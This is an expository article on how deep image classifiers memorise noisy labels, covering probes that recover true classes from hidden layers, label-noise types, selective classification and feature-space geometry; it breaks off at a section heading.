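# Feature learning, memorisation and abstention in deep networks trained on noisy labels

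## Label noise, memorisation and what it means to reject an example

Image classifiers, like most supervised machine-learning systems, learn from examples labelled by people or programs. Some of those labels are wrong, because crowd workers misjudge pictures, labels taken from the web often don't describe the image, and some images are hard even for specialists to label. *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (Ketha and Ramaswamy, 2026) cites estimates that between 8% and 38.5% of labels in real-world datasets are corrupted. Researchers call these errors label noise, a term that covers errors in the labels but not in the inputs. A deep network, which passes its input through many layers of adjustable weights, can fit such a dataset completely, including the wrong labels. Researchers say a network memorises when it fits labels that no general pattern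 predicts.

After enough training, a network shown a photograph of a cat labelled "dog" outputs "dog" for it with near certainty. Yet a hidden layer's activations for that photograph can still lie among those for other cats. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, measured this effect on handwritten digits, with about 36% of the training labels changed. They trained a network until it fitted nearly all the given labels or had run for 500 passes through the data. Then they classified the training digits again, using only the activations of one middle layer, and recovered the true class for over 90% of them. Only 64% of the labels were correct, so at least 26 of every 36 mislabelled digits must have been assigned their true class.

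### How a network fits a wrong label

A classifier for K classes ends in K scores, one per class. The softmax function turns the scores a into positive numbers that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(aᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ)

The class with the largest pᵢ is the network's answer, and that value is its confidence. The K numbers always add up to one, and a standard network has no output for "none of these" or "cannot tell", so every input gets a class, even a photograph of a teapot given to an animal classifier.

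Training adjusts the weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss, L = −Σᵢ tᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the predicted probability of class i, and tᵢ is 1 for the given label and 0 for every other class. The loss is therefore minus the logarithm of the probability of the given label. If a three-class network scores the cat photograph 4 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for deer, softmax converts these scores to probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The loss is 0.07 if the label is "cat" and 3.07 if it is "dog". The derivative of the loss with respect to each score is pᵢ − tᵢ, so with the label "dog" a training step pushes the dog score up in proportion to 0.953 and the cat score down in proportion to 0.936. With the label "cat", it would push the cat score up in proportion to only 0.064. Networks tend to fit correct labels first, but the loss depends on the given label and not the true class, so training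 also pushes them to fit wrong labels.

To locate the error within the network, it helps to split the network at a hidden layer and write f(x) = g(φ(x)). The first part, φ, turns the input x into features, the numbers that layer computes, and the read-out g turns those features into class scores. If the split is at the last hidden layer, g is a single layer of weighted sums; an earlier split leaves more of the network in g. Two pictures with identical features get identical scores, so a network that has memorised the label "dog" for one cat picture must give that picture features that differ from those of the other cats. The difference can be small. The picture's features may be close to those of the other cats in most of several hundred dimensions and still differ enough in a few for the read-out to distinguish it.

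A probe tests what the features encode. The experimenter freezes the network, records the features of many examples, and fits a simple classifier to them. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced linear probes to study what individual layers contribute. Latent generalisation is a probe's accuracy on correctly labelled test data. The experimenter compares it with the whole network's accuracy on the same data.

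### Kinds of label noise and their arithmetic

Symmetric noise is the simplest kind of label noise and the one experimenters use most. They pick a fraction p of the training examples at random and redraw each label uniformly from all K classes. The new label matches the original with probability 1/K, so the expected share of labels that change is p(1 − 1/K). With ten classes, 20% corruption changes 18% of labels on average, 40% changes 36%, 80% changes 72%, and 100% changes 90%.

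Papers differ on this convention, which makes their noise rates awkward to compare. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) and *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (2026) define symmetric noise as moving every corrupted label to one of the other K − 1 classes, so a rate of 20% means that 20% of labels are wrong. The discrepancy matters more at high rates. With ten classes, a 90% rate under this definition is equivalent to complete randomisation under the redrawing rule.

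In class-dependent noise, the probability that an example receives a given label depends on its true class. These transition probabilities form a table with one row for each true class and one column for each possible label. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) imitated plausible human mistakes in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, by relabelling some trucks as automobiles, some birds as airplanes, some deer as horses, some cats as dogs and some dogs as cats.

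At the same noise rate, wrong labels do more damage when they concentrate on one class than when they spread evenly over many. Suppose a classifier assigns each kind of picture its most common label. If the wrong labels on cat pictures are spread evenly over nine other classes, "cat" remains the most common label until 90% of the labels are wrong. If every wrong label is "dog", then "dog" overtakes "cat" at 50%. Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022) derived the general rule in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*. When errors spread evenly over s wrong classes, accuracy collapses near a noise rate of s/(s + 1). This result applies to an ideal classifier that predicts the most common label. A network that reproduces each training label individually can do much worse well below that rate.

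Structured noise is concentrated on inputs that share a visible feature. Thulasidasan, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019) constructed two clear examples in *Combating Label Noise in Deep Learning Using Abstention*. In one, they smudged a tenth of the training images and randomised the labels of only those images. In the other, they randomised the labels of every monkey image, which is also class-dependent noise, so the categories overlap. In both cases, visible features of the image indicate that labels on similar images are unreliable.

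Natural labelling errors often have a cause in the input itself. Islam and colleagues lowered the contrast of a dog photograph step by step until the fur, snout and ears had faded, leaving only a silhouette that could pass for a black cat. Much of the literature calls such noise instance-dependent, because the chance of error varies from one input to the next. The location of these errors matters as well as their number. In tests on artificial data with two input dimensions, Oyen and colleagues found that noise aimed at the least ambiguous points, far from any class boundary, cut accuracy significantly at rates of only 10% and 20%.

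A faded photograph of a dog and a sharp photograph of a cat labelled "dog" pose different problems. The faded photograph is a confusing input, and a model can learn to abstain on similar inputs. Under symmetric noise, the mislabelled cat looks like any other cat because its label was drawn at random, regardless of what the picture shows, so the error is only in the pairing of picture and label.

### The random-label experiment

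The modern study of memorisation starts with Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced all the training labels with random ones and trained standard image networks with the same settings as for the true labels. The random labels stayed fixed throughout training, so the networks could memorise them, but there was no pattern linking them to the images. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, they switched off the usual safeguards against overfitting, such as penalties on large weights and random cropping of the images.

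| Network | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Every network fitted the random labels almost perfectly but scored only 10% on the test images, which is chance. Training took longer than with true labels by only a small constant factor. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% accuracy on random training labels and 0.11% on the test set, where guessing gives 0.1%. With two safeguards turned back on (a penalty on large weights, and dropout, which randomly silences units during training), its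 training accuracy was still 91.18%.

Proving that such weights exist is not hard. Zhang and colleagues showed that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can produce any labelling of n distinct inputs of dimension d. The construction projects all inputs onto a line so that no two coincide, and places the threshold of one hidden unit just before each point. The first point then activates one unit, the next point two, and so on, so we can solve for the output weights one at a time. For their cropped CIFAR-10 images, the formula gives 102,352 weights, while the small Inception network had about 1.65 million. The surprise was that ordinary training found a memorising solution so easily.

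The experiment undercut the standard account of why networks generalise. Classical learning theory bounds the gap between training and test accuracy using the richness of the set of functions a model can express. The small Inception network can express the same functions whichever labels it trains on, yet its gap was 14 points with true labels and 90 with random ones. A bound that depends only on richness must therefore be at least 90 points, which is too loose to explain the 14-point gap.

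The classical notion of simplicity still has no established replacement. Many newer proposals hold that training favours simple solutions among all those that fit the data, with simplicity measured, for example, by the overall size of the weights. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, object that no theorem links these properties of individual models to good generalisation, as one did for the classical notion. Zhang and colleagues had already found a counterexample with a simpler kind of model on handwritten digits. Changing the preprocessing increased the size of the smallest-weight solution from about 220 to 390 but halved the test error.

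Training on fully random labels shows how much a network can memorise, but partially corrupted labels are more informative because they leave a true pattern to learn. Zhang and colleagues replaced varying fractions of the CIFAR-10 labels with random ones and found that the networks fitted the training set perfectly at every level of corruption, while test error rose steadily towards 90%. At intermediate levels, the networks fitted every wrong label and still classified new images better than chance. Test accuracy alone does not show whether the wrong labels damaged the features or only the read-out.

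### What "rejecting a noisy sample" can mean

Papers on label noise use "reject" for three different tasks, and a method that works for one may not help with the others.

A training method can keep a network from fitting a wrong label, so that the network still classifies a cat mislabelled "dog" as "cat". Early stopping, which ends training when accuracy on held-out data peaks, often has this effect. So do methods such as Co-Teaching, in which two networks train side by side and each picks the low-loss examples from which the other learns. The resulting network still assigns a class to every input rather than abstaining.

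Flagging is a different task that produces a list of suspect training examples for someone to remove or relabel. It uses both the picture and its label, so a mismatch between them is evidence against the example even when the picture is clear.

At test time a classifier has no label to consult, so it must decide whether to abstain using only the input. *Abstaining Machine Learning* (Schuster, 2024) distinguishes between abstaining because the input resembles several classes at once and abstaining because it resembles nothing in the training data. Neither reason applies to a sharp photograph of a cat, which the classifier should label "cat" whatever label a similar picture had in training. For all three tasks, Thulasidasan and colleagues used an extra output that stands for abstaining, and it behaved quite differently from one task to the next.

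In work on label noise, "robust features" are features that wrong labels have changed little. Robustness has a different meaning in research on adversarial examples (inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to force an error), where it means resistance to the attack. Evidence for one kind of robustness is not evidence for the other, and Thulasidasan and colleagues explicitly did not address adversarial inputs.

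*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) defines the coverage of a classifier that may abstain as the share of inputs it answers, and its selective risk as the error rate on those answers. Suppose a network classifies ten photographs. Its predictions with confidence 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.90, 0.84, 0.75 and 0.55 are right, and those with confidence 0.93, 0.62 and 0.41 are wrong. If it answers everything, coverage is 100% and selective risk is 30%. If it abstains below 0.70, it answers seven and gets one wrong, so coverage is 70% and selective risk is about 14%. To avoid the error at 0.93, it would have to abstain on everything below 0.95, which leaves three answers and a coverage of 30%. A perfect ranking would have given the three errors the lowest confidence, and the network could then have reached zero risk at 70% coverage.

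With clean training labels, real networks can come fairly close to such a ranking. Geifman and El-Yaniv took a CIFAR-10 network with 93.54% accuracy, set a confidence threshold for a target error of 1%, and measured 0.92% error at 78.56% coverage.

Selective risk measures the classifier's own errors only when the test labels are correct. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, count label noise as an irreducible source of error that forces even a perfect classifier to abstain on some inputs. Abstaining helps when the noise is concentrated on recognisable inputs, but not when it is symmetric. If 18% of test labels are wrong at random, a perfect classifier will have a selective risk of about 18% at every coverage, because every input is equally likely to be mislabelled.

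## What probes recover from networks that have memorised wrong labels

A network that has memorised wrong labels does badly on new images, and there are two possible reasons. Training may have rearranged the features in every layer to suit the wrong labels, so that no layer still separates the true classes well. Or at least one layer may still separate them, but the read-out misuses its input. In 2025 Ketha and Ramaswamy investigated which explanation is right, a question few people had studied. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* had avoided networks trained on random labels, on the grounds that measurements on them would be "entirely meaningless".

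The probes were trained on the same corrupted labels as the network, so better labels can't explain why a probe would classify new images more accurately than the network does. If one does, its layer must hold information that the network's read-out doesn't use. A probe that does no better than the network proves little, since a different probe might have succeeded.

### The minimum-angle probe

To build the probe, Ketha and Ramaswamy pass every training image through the network up to the chosen layer and record its features there as a vector (a list of numbers). They group these vectors by given label, right or wrong, and add the negative of every vector to its group, which centres the group on zero. They then use principal component analysis to find the directions along which each group varies most, and keep enough directions to account for 99% of the variance. These directions span the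 class's subspace, which is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent through zero.

A new image with features x gets the class whose subspace lies at the smallest angle to x. The probe finds this angle by projecting x onto the subspace, which means finding the nearest point in it. If p₁, …, pₘ are perpendicular directions of length one that span the subspace of class c, the angle θ satisfies

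cos² θ = [(x·p₁)² + … + (x·pₘ)²] / |x|²

Suppose a layer has only three features. The "cat" subspace is the line along the first axis, and the "dog" subspace is the line along the second. For an image with features (3, 1, 1), cos² θ is 9/11 for cat and 1/11 for dog. The angles are about 25° and 72°, so the probe classifies the image as "cat".

Wrong labels affect the subspaces, because the group labelled "cat" includes pictures of other things. But under symmetric noise, those pictures come evenly from all the other classes. With ten equally common classes and 80% corruption, 28% of the pictures labelled "cat" are cats, and each of the other nine classes supplies 8%. Cats are still the largest class in the group by a wide margin, so they may well determine the directions that matter most. This plausibly explains why the probe works, but nobody has established it, and Ketha and Ramaswamy call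 the reasons "largely unclear".

### How far the probe beats the network

Ketha and Ramaswamy tested eight pairings of network and dataset. They trained a fully connected network with four hidden layers (MLP) on MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10. They trained a small convolutional network (CNN) on the same two datasets and on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing. AlexNet, a larger convolutional network, was trained on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which have 100 and 200 classes. ResNet-18, which has shortcut connections that let signals skip layers, was trained on CIFAR-10. They trained each pairing three times at each corruption level (20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%), except that they did not train ResNet-18 at 100%.

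The table shows percentage accuracy on correctly labelled test images. Each cell lists the network's own accuracy, then the accuracy of the probe on the network's best layer.

| Network and dataset | 20% corruption | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 87.4 → 96.9 | 73.3 → 96.5 | 54.2 → 94.8 | 32.1 → 83.4 |
| MLP, CIFAR-10 | 48.6 → 53.4 | 40.4 → 50.2 | 30.6 → 44.9 | 19.7 → 32.4 |
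| CNN, MNIST | 87.5 → 96.1 | 69.4 → 95.2 | 47.1 → 93.6 | 28.3 → 85.2 |
| CNN, Fashion-MNIST | 77.7 → 83.6 | 61.4 → 81.9 | 43.3 → 80.0 | 25.6 → 73.9 |
| CNN, CIFAR-10 | 60.5 → 61.9 | 46.2 → 49.0 | 31.0 → 39.3 | 18.3 → 29.3 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 28.4 → 38.0 | 20.5 → 31.4 | 9.6 → 15.9 | 3.4 → 5.0 |
| AlexNet, Tiny ImageNet | 9.7 → 12.4 | 5.4 → 8.4 | 2.0 → 2.9 | 0.7 → 0.8 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 67.4 → 67.1 | 51.5 → 62.0 | 34.5 → 57.7 | 20.0 → 43.9 |

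Ketha and Ramaswamy's most striking results are at 80% corruption. On MNIST, the probe on the MLP still classifies more than 80% of new digits correctly, while the network gets about 34%. On Fashion-MNIST, the figures are about 75% and 25%. Below 100% corruption, the best probe does worse than the network only for ResNet-18 at 20%, by 0.3 points.

The paper's headline gains, such as 159.93% for MNIST and 189.00% for Fashion-MNIST, are much larger than the percentage-point gains because they are relative. A rise in accuracy from 25.6% to 73.9% is 48 percentage points, or 189% of the starting value. The difference matters most when the starting accuracy is near zero. AlexNet's "45%" improvement on CIFAR-100 at 80% corruption is a rise of 1.5 points, from 3.4% to 5.0%. The strong evidence for latent generalisation therefore comes from the ten-class datasets, especially the two easiest.

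The best layer was chosen by its score on the test images. With 10,000 test images and a handful of layers, luck in that choice can't account for gains of 40 points. But someone who had only the corrupted data wouldn't know which layer to use, and probes on some layers do worse than the network.

Ketha and Ramaswamy trained without dropout, early stopping or batch normalisation (which rescales activations during training), as studies of memorisation often do. This lowers the baselines, and their ResNet-18 reached only 80.0% on CIFAR-10 even with every label correct. In *Towards Robust Learning with Different Label Noise Distributions*, Ortego, Arazo and colleagues (2019) trained a close relative of ResNet-18 on the same images with random shifts and flips and a penalty on large weights, and reached 93.9%. With 40% of the labels wrong, their network still memorised wrong labels, and its accuracy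 fell from a peak of 83.3% to 55.1% by the last pass through the data. A gap between early and late accuracy therefore exists under ordinary training too, though the probe's advantage there may differ from the figures in the table.

The early-stopped network is a more demanding baseline for the probes than the fully trained one. For several pairings of network and dataset, Ketha and Ramaswamy recorded the network's best test accuracy at any point in training. On MNIST, the early-stopped MLP stays above 90% even at 80% corruption, so the probe, at 83.4%, recovers most but not all of the accuracy lost in later training. On Fashion-MNIST, the best probe comes close to the early-stopped network. Only AlexNet on CIFAR-100, at corruption below 60%, had a layer whose probe clearly did better than early stopping. The probes therefore mostly recover accuracy that the network had reached earlier in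 training and then lost.

The minimum-angle probe isn't special, either. Ketha and Ramaswamy tried five standard classifiers on the same features and the same corrupted labels:

- logistic regression, which is a single softmax layer
- a vote among the five nearest training examples
- linear discriminant analysis, which models all classes as clouds of the same shape
- quadratic discriminant analysis, which gives each class a cloud of its own shape
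- the nearest class mean, which compares an image with the average of each class

All five probes gave broadly similar accuracy, and none was consistently best. The nearest class mean, the simplest of them, generally did best on the CNNs. The minimum-angle probe was more accurate than both the nearest class mean and logistic regression on most layers of the MNIST MLP and of AlexNet on CIFAR-100 at 20% and 40% corruption.

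Using fewer directions per class also often helped. On the MNIST MLP and the Fashion-MNIST CNN, subspaces that covered 75%, 50% or 25% of the variance, or had just one direction, often beat those that covered 99%. This fits the idea that the main directions reflect the true class and the minor ones mostly reflect mislabelled examples. However, AlexNet on CIFAR-100 did better with 99% at the two lower corruption levels.

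### Probes that get the true labels

Ketha and Ramaswamy also rebuilt the subspaces from the true training labels, without changing the memorised network. Accuracy usually rose, often by a lot at 80% corruption, where it reached 95.8% for the MLP on MNIST, 79.9% for the CNN on Fashion-MNIST, 65.8% for ResNet-18 and 15.0% for AlexNet on CIFAR-100. Even after training on completely random labels, when the networks themselves were at chance, these probes reached 95% on MNIST and 69% on Fashion-MNIST. The AlexNet probe reached 4% on CIFAR-100, where chance is 1%.

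These figures measure something different from those in the table. A probe built from true labels uses tens of thousands of correct labels that the network never saw. Its success shows that the features still separate the true classes, but it does not provide a way to find those classes from the noisy data alone. It also does not show that training created the separation, since a probe can do well even on a network with random, untrained weights. The probe built from corrupted labels is the relevant evidence for the claim that a network does not use information available to it.

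### New images and mislabelled training images

A probe that classifies new images well might also be able to correct the training labels. To test this, Ketha and Ramaswamy picked the best layer using a fifth of the test images, replaced every training label with the probe's prediction, and trained the network further on the relabelled data for up to 30 passes.

The share of wrong labels that the probe corrected varied widely between networks. On the MNIST CNN, it corrected 94% of them at 20% corruption and 72% at 80%. On the Fashion-MNIST CNN, it corrected 81% and 66%. On the MNIST MLP, the share fell from 78% to 8%, and for AlexNet on CIFAR-100 it stayed below 0.5%. The AlexNet probe tended to repeat the wrong labels of training images, but at 40% corruption it raised accuracy on new images from the network's 20.5% to 31.4%.

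The probe's own memorisation probably explains part of this. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, and AlexNet's widest layers have 4,096 features. The 500 images that share a label span at most 500 dimensions, so a subspace that covers 99% of their variance passes very close to nearly all of them, regardless of what they show. The angle between a mislabelled image and the subspace for its wrong label is therefore close to zero.

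In another experiment that supports this reading, Ketha and Ramaswamy used shuffled labels to build probes for networks trained on correct ones. On AlexNet the probe reproduced the shuffled labels with high accuracy, even though those labels had played no part in forming the features. On the MNIST MLP and the Fashion-MNIST CNN its accuracy was much lower. A low correction rate is therefore weak evidence that the features themselves encode the wrong label.

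The layer that classifies new images most accurately may be a poor choice for finding wrong labels. On the MNIST MLP at 40% corruption, the layer that Ketha and Ramaswamy chose for its accuracy on new digits corrected only 39% of the wrong labels, while the middle layer recovered over 90% of the true classes.

Further training on the corrected labels improved the MNIST MLP and all three CNNs, in some cases by a lot. It did little for the MLP on CIFAR-10 or for AlexNet on CIFAR-100, as expected given that the labels had hardly changed. On Tiny ImageNet at 20% corruption, it lowered test accuracy. The probe fixed 6% of the wrong labels but replaced 24% of the correct ones with wrong ones, which raised the share of wrong labels from about 20% to about 38%.

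### When the network and its features part ways

All these measurements come from the end of training. In a follow-up published in March 2026, Ketha and Ramaswamy ran the probe on copies of the networks saved throughout training. In most cases, the network's accuracy and the probe's accuracy rise together over the first passes through the data and peak at about the same time. Accuracy then falls sharply for the network as it fits the wrong labels, while the probe's accuracy on the best layers falls less and levels off higher.

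The useful features seem to form early, while the network is still learning the true pattern, and later training damages them less than it damages the network's answers. Ketha and Ramaswamy suggest that a common mechanism drives the early rise in both probe and network accuracy, but they have no explanation for why the two later diverge. In ResNet-18, by contrast, the probes improve more slowly than the network at first, and the accuracy of the probe on the earliest layer barely changes throughout training.

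A possible objection to the original result is that the read-out could not have done what the probe does. The formula for the angle squares the products x·p, so the probe's boundaries between classes are curved, while the last layer of a network computes only weighted sums. If the probe's success at that layer depended on the squares, it would be unfair to say that the read-out had failed to use the information.

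Ketha and Ramaswamy answered this with a simpler probe that also computes only weighted sums. For each class, it keeps only the direction along which the class varies most. Principal component analysis doesn't determine the sign of this direction, so they orient it towards the average of the class's training features. This gives a unit vector v for each class, and the probe picks the class with the largest v·x. It often beat the minimum-angle probe, especially at high corruption, but did substantially worse on the two earliest layers of ResNet-18, which were the minimum-angle probe's best layers on that network.

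### Writing the probe into the network

The new probe is linear, so it can replace the network's final layer. That layer scores class i as aᵢ = wᵢ·φ(x) + bᵢ, where φ(x) is the output of the last hidden layer, wᵢ is a weight vector and bᵢ is a constant. Ketha and Ramaswamy replaced each wᵢ with the probe's vector for that class and set every bᵢ to zero. The edited network then gives the same answers as the probe applied to the last hidden layer. The edit needs no further training and uses only the corrupted labels.

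In most cases this edit immediately improved test accuracy on networks from the later part of training, by as much as the probe had outperformed them. Where Ketha and Ramaswamy also plotted accuracy on the corrupted training labels, it settled at about the share of labels that were correct, except at 100% corruption, so the edited networks had largely stopped reproducing the wrong labels. With the new weights, the networks evidently relied little on whatever distinguishes a mislabelled cat's features from those of other cats.

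This is the best evidence that the read-out was at fault, at least in the MLPs and small CNNs, and the results from logistic regression strengthen it. A logistic regression probe has the same form as the final layer and uses the same features and labels. Unlike the single-direction probe, it finds its weights by minimising the cross-entropy loss on those labels. In most networks, its accuracy on at least one or two layers fell along with the network's own after the early peak. Late in training at high corruption, the single-direction probe was almost always more accurate. Ketha and Ramaswamy suspect that the loss is responsible, because minimising it pushes a classifier to fit the corrupted labels, while the single-direction probe just summarises each class. They offer this as speculation, but it fits what happens when training continues.

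To see whether the repair lasts, they edited networks after 40 passes through the data and then trained them for 60 more on the same corrupted labels. The CNNs on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST kept most of their gain at low and moderate corruption. In many other cases the gain shrank, though the network usually stayed ahead of an unedited copy. The CNN on CIFAR-10 improved briefly and then followed much the same path as its unedited copy. The MLP on CIFAR-10 at 80% corruption ended up worse than its unedited copy. These curves come from single runs, so small differences mean little.

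The edit failed on ResNet-18, often leaving the network less accurate than the original, especially at lower corruption. None of the probes that Ketha and Ramaswamy tried on this network's later layers did better than the network, so there was no gain at the last layer to transfer into the weights. The minimum-angle probe's gains came from early layers with 16,384 features each, and nobody has found a way to write those gains into the weights.

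ResNet-18 is the most modern design tested, so its failure is hard to dismiss. The experiments did not include transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. Adding light dropout to the CNNs and ResNet-18 made little difference to how the single-direction probe's accuracy developed, so a lack of regularisation probably does not explain the failure.

### Which layers take the damage

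Researchers disagree about where in a network memorisation happens. *Probing Layer-Wise Memorization and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks via Model Stitching* (2026) describes the published findings as contradictory. Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of probe. On the Fashion-MNIST CNN, the minimum-angle probe finds good features in the early layers but not in the later ones, while the single-direction probe does about as well on the later layers as on the early ones.

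Ortego and colleagues ran a different kind of test on a larger dataset, 100 classes of ImageNet with about 127,000 images shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels. Some versions of the dataset had symmetric label noise, and others had class-dependent noise, with errors that followed the confusions of four existing ImageNet classifiers. In two further versions, they kept the labels but replaced some images with ones from outside the 100 classes.

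They trained a network with four blocks of layers on each version and then fitted a linear probe to the averaged output of each block. The probe classified images from 25 other ImageNet classes, which the network had never learned, so it measured how useful the features were for a new task. They fitted it with the new task's labels instead of the corrupted ones, and in this respect it resembles Ketha and Ramaswamy's probes built from true labels.

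With 40% symmetric noise, test accuracy on the original 100 classes peaked at 69.9% and ended at 54.6%, a clear sign that the networks had memorised wrong labels. Yet Ortego and colleagues found that the noise hurt the probe only on the last of the four blocks. On the first three, the probe did as well as on networks trained on cleaner labels. This held for both symmetric and class-dependent noise, and a repeat with 32 × 32 pixel images gave similar results. The finding also fits the prediction in *On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* that resetting the last few layers to their weights from earlier in training restores generalisation.

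The exception was 80% symmetric noise, where the probe did worse on all four blocks. Ortego and colleagues always moved a corrupted label to a different class, so 80% of the labels were wrong, compared with 72% at Ketha and Ramaswamy's 80% level. The network's own accuracy fell from a peak of 49.2% to 14.1%. At this noise level, poor early features contribute to the failure, so replacing only the read-out would not fix it.

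Even the milder results may somewhat understate the damage from memorisation, because the memorising networks in this experiment trained with mixup. Mixup blends pairs of images and their labels, which makes individual wrong labels harder to fit. Ordinary training might harm the early blocks more.

In both sets of experiments, the later layers of the ResNets degraded most. In the MLPs and small CNNs, however, the last hidden layer kept enough of the true pattern for a new set of final weights to recover it.

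## How clean and mislabelled examples lie in feature space

Ketha and Ramaswamy showed that probes can recover true classes from networks that have memorised wrong labels. But a probe's accuracy is one number for a whole layer, so you can't tell from it whether a cat mislabelled "dog" lies among the other cats, among the dogs, or apart from both. Many papers try to answer this with two-dimensional plots of the features, which are easy to misread.

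### What a two-dimensional picture keeps

The last hidden layer of an image classifier often has 512 features or more, too many to plot directly. Principal component analysis (PCA) reduces them to two dimensions by plotting each point by its position along the two directions in which the data vary most. Two points that are far apart in the other directions can land on the same spot, but the projection never moves points further apart. If a straight line separates two groups in the plot, a flat boundary also separates them in the full feature space. Groups that overlap in the plot may still be separable in the full space.

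A two-dimensional PCA plot can discard most of the variance between class centres. Late in training, these centres tend to be equally distant from one another. Ten such centres span nine dimensions and vary equally in all of them, so the plot keeps only 2/9, or 22%, of the variance between them. With 100 classes, it keeps 2%.

The other two common methods, t-SNE and UMAP, are designed to keep neighbours together instead. t-SNE converts the distances from each point into probabilities, which are high for close neighbours and almost zero for distant points. It then moves the dots on the page until their distances give similar probabilities. It penalises separating close neighbours much more heavily than placing distant points close together. UMAP links each point to its nearest neighbours and lays out the resulting graph in a similar way. A reader can therefore put some trust in which dots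 lie next to each other, but not in the size of clusters or the gaps between them. t-SNE also adjusts its scale around each point, so a tight cluster and a loose one can look equally dense.

In their standard forms, none of these methods uses labels. The experimenter colours the dots afterwards, and colouring them by true class or by given label can create opposite impressions. Suppose 40 of 100 cats are labelled as dogs, and 40 of 100 dogs as cats. If a layer arranges the pictures by true class, the plot shows two clusters. Each cluster has a single colour when the dots are coloured by true class, but a 60:40 mixture when they are coloured by given label, which makes the network seem to have learned little. If further training rearranges the features to follow the given labels, the plot still shows two clusters, but now colouring by given label produces the single colours and colouring by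 true class produces the mixture. A claim that a network "separates the classes" therefore means little unless we know which labels define the classes.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Harnessing Feature Embedding for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 45% class-dependent label noise and used t-SNE to plot the last hidden layer's features for the training images. They coloured the same points by true class, by given label and by the network's prediction. After 30 epochs (passes through the data), images of the same true class clustered together, and the clusters contained a mix of given labels. The predictions were much closer to the true classes than the given labels were, but they contained visible errors, especially in three of the classes. They concluded that early in training, features are more robust to wrong labels than predictions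 are.

They also tested this numerically with 40% class-dependent noise, repeatedly blending each image's label with those of its nearest neighbours in feature space. The blended labels matched the true classes much more often than the network's predictions did. This supports their conclusion, but blending also averages out errors across many labels, so the features may not fully explain the higher accuracy.

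In the plots, the features still clustered well by true class after 100 epochs, but by epoch 200 they had come to fit the given labels. A plot from epoch 30 is therefore poor evidence of how the features cluster in the finished network.

### Memorisation layer by layer

The main study of where this change happens is *On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, which Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues published in 2021. Their main experiment used VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, and CIFAR-100. They randomly permuted the labels of half the training images and trained for up to 1,000 epochs, or until the network fitted more than 99% of the given labels. They then compared four groups:

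- **unpermuted:** training images that kept their correct labels
- **permuted:** images with random labels, grouped by those labels
- **restored:** the same images as in the permuted group, but grouped by true class
- **test:** new images, grouped by true class

The permuted and restored groups contain the same points, coloured by two sets of labels. The permuted group includes the few images that received their true label by chance. If they were excluded, an image labelled "dog" could never be a dog, so the labels would no longer be pure noise.

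Early in training, the network classified many of the permuted images correctly, even though it was training on random labels for them. Stephenson and colleagues made UMAP plots of the final layer's features for ten of the classes. When test accuracy peaked, the unpermuted, restored and test groups each separated by class, while the permuted group was mixed. By the last epoch, the permuted group had separated and the restored group had become mixed. In a slightly earlier layer, however, the restored images still showed some separation by true class at the end of training, and they resembled the unpermuted and test images. That plot was noisier because classes are less distinct in earlier layers.

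To avoid relying on pictures, they also measured the geometry in the full feature space. They treated the features of 50 images from one class as a cloud, which they called a manifold, and compared 100 such clouds. Their main measure was manifold capacity:

α = P / N

Here N is the number of feature dimensions, and P is the largest number of clouds that a flat boundary can usually separate when each whole cloud is randomly assigned to one of two groups. A high capacity means the classes are easy to separate.

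If the 50 images in a cloud have nothing in common, the boundary has to separate each one individually. By a classical theorem, a boundary in N dimensions can separate about 2N unrelated points, or 2N/50 clouds, so the minimum capacity is 2/50 = 0.04 clouds per dimension. Separating 100 clouds takes about 2,500 dimensions at that minimum, compared with 1,000 at a capacity of 0.1.

Two other measures help to explain the capacity. The manifold radius is how far the points that determine the boundary spread out within a cloud, and the manifold dimension is roughly the number of directions in which they spread. Clouds are easier to separate when both are small.

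At the best epoch, capacity rose with depth while radius and dimension fell for the unpermuted, restored and test groups. The restored and test groups did not differ significantly. Capacity for the permuted group stayed near its lower bound in every layer, so the network had not yet grouped images by their random labels.

After memorisation, the early layers looked almost the same as before. From the second-last convolutional layer onwards, however, the capacity of the permuted group rose sharply, and that of the restored group fell below its level at the best epoch. The last few layers mixed together the true classes that the early layers had separated. The early layers' gradients stayed sizeable until well after memorisation, so a lack of training signal does not explain why these layers changed so little.

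Stephenson and colleagues found a similar pattern in ResNet-18, where only the last two measured layers showed clear memorisation. The pattern also appeared when ResNet-18 was trained on Tiny ImageNet, although the network had not memorised all the labels after 1,000 epochs. It was weaker in AlexNet. In a plain five-layer network trained on artificial data, memorisation appeared earlier, with the permuted groups beginning to separate after the second layer.

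### Rewinding one layer

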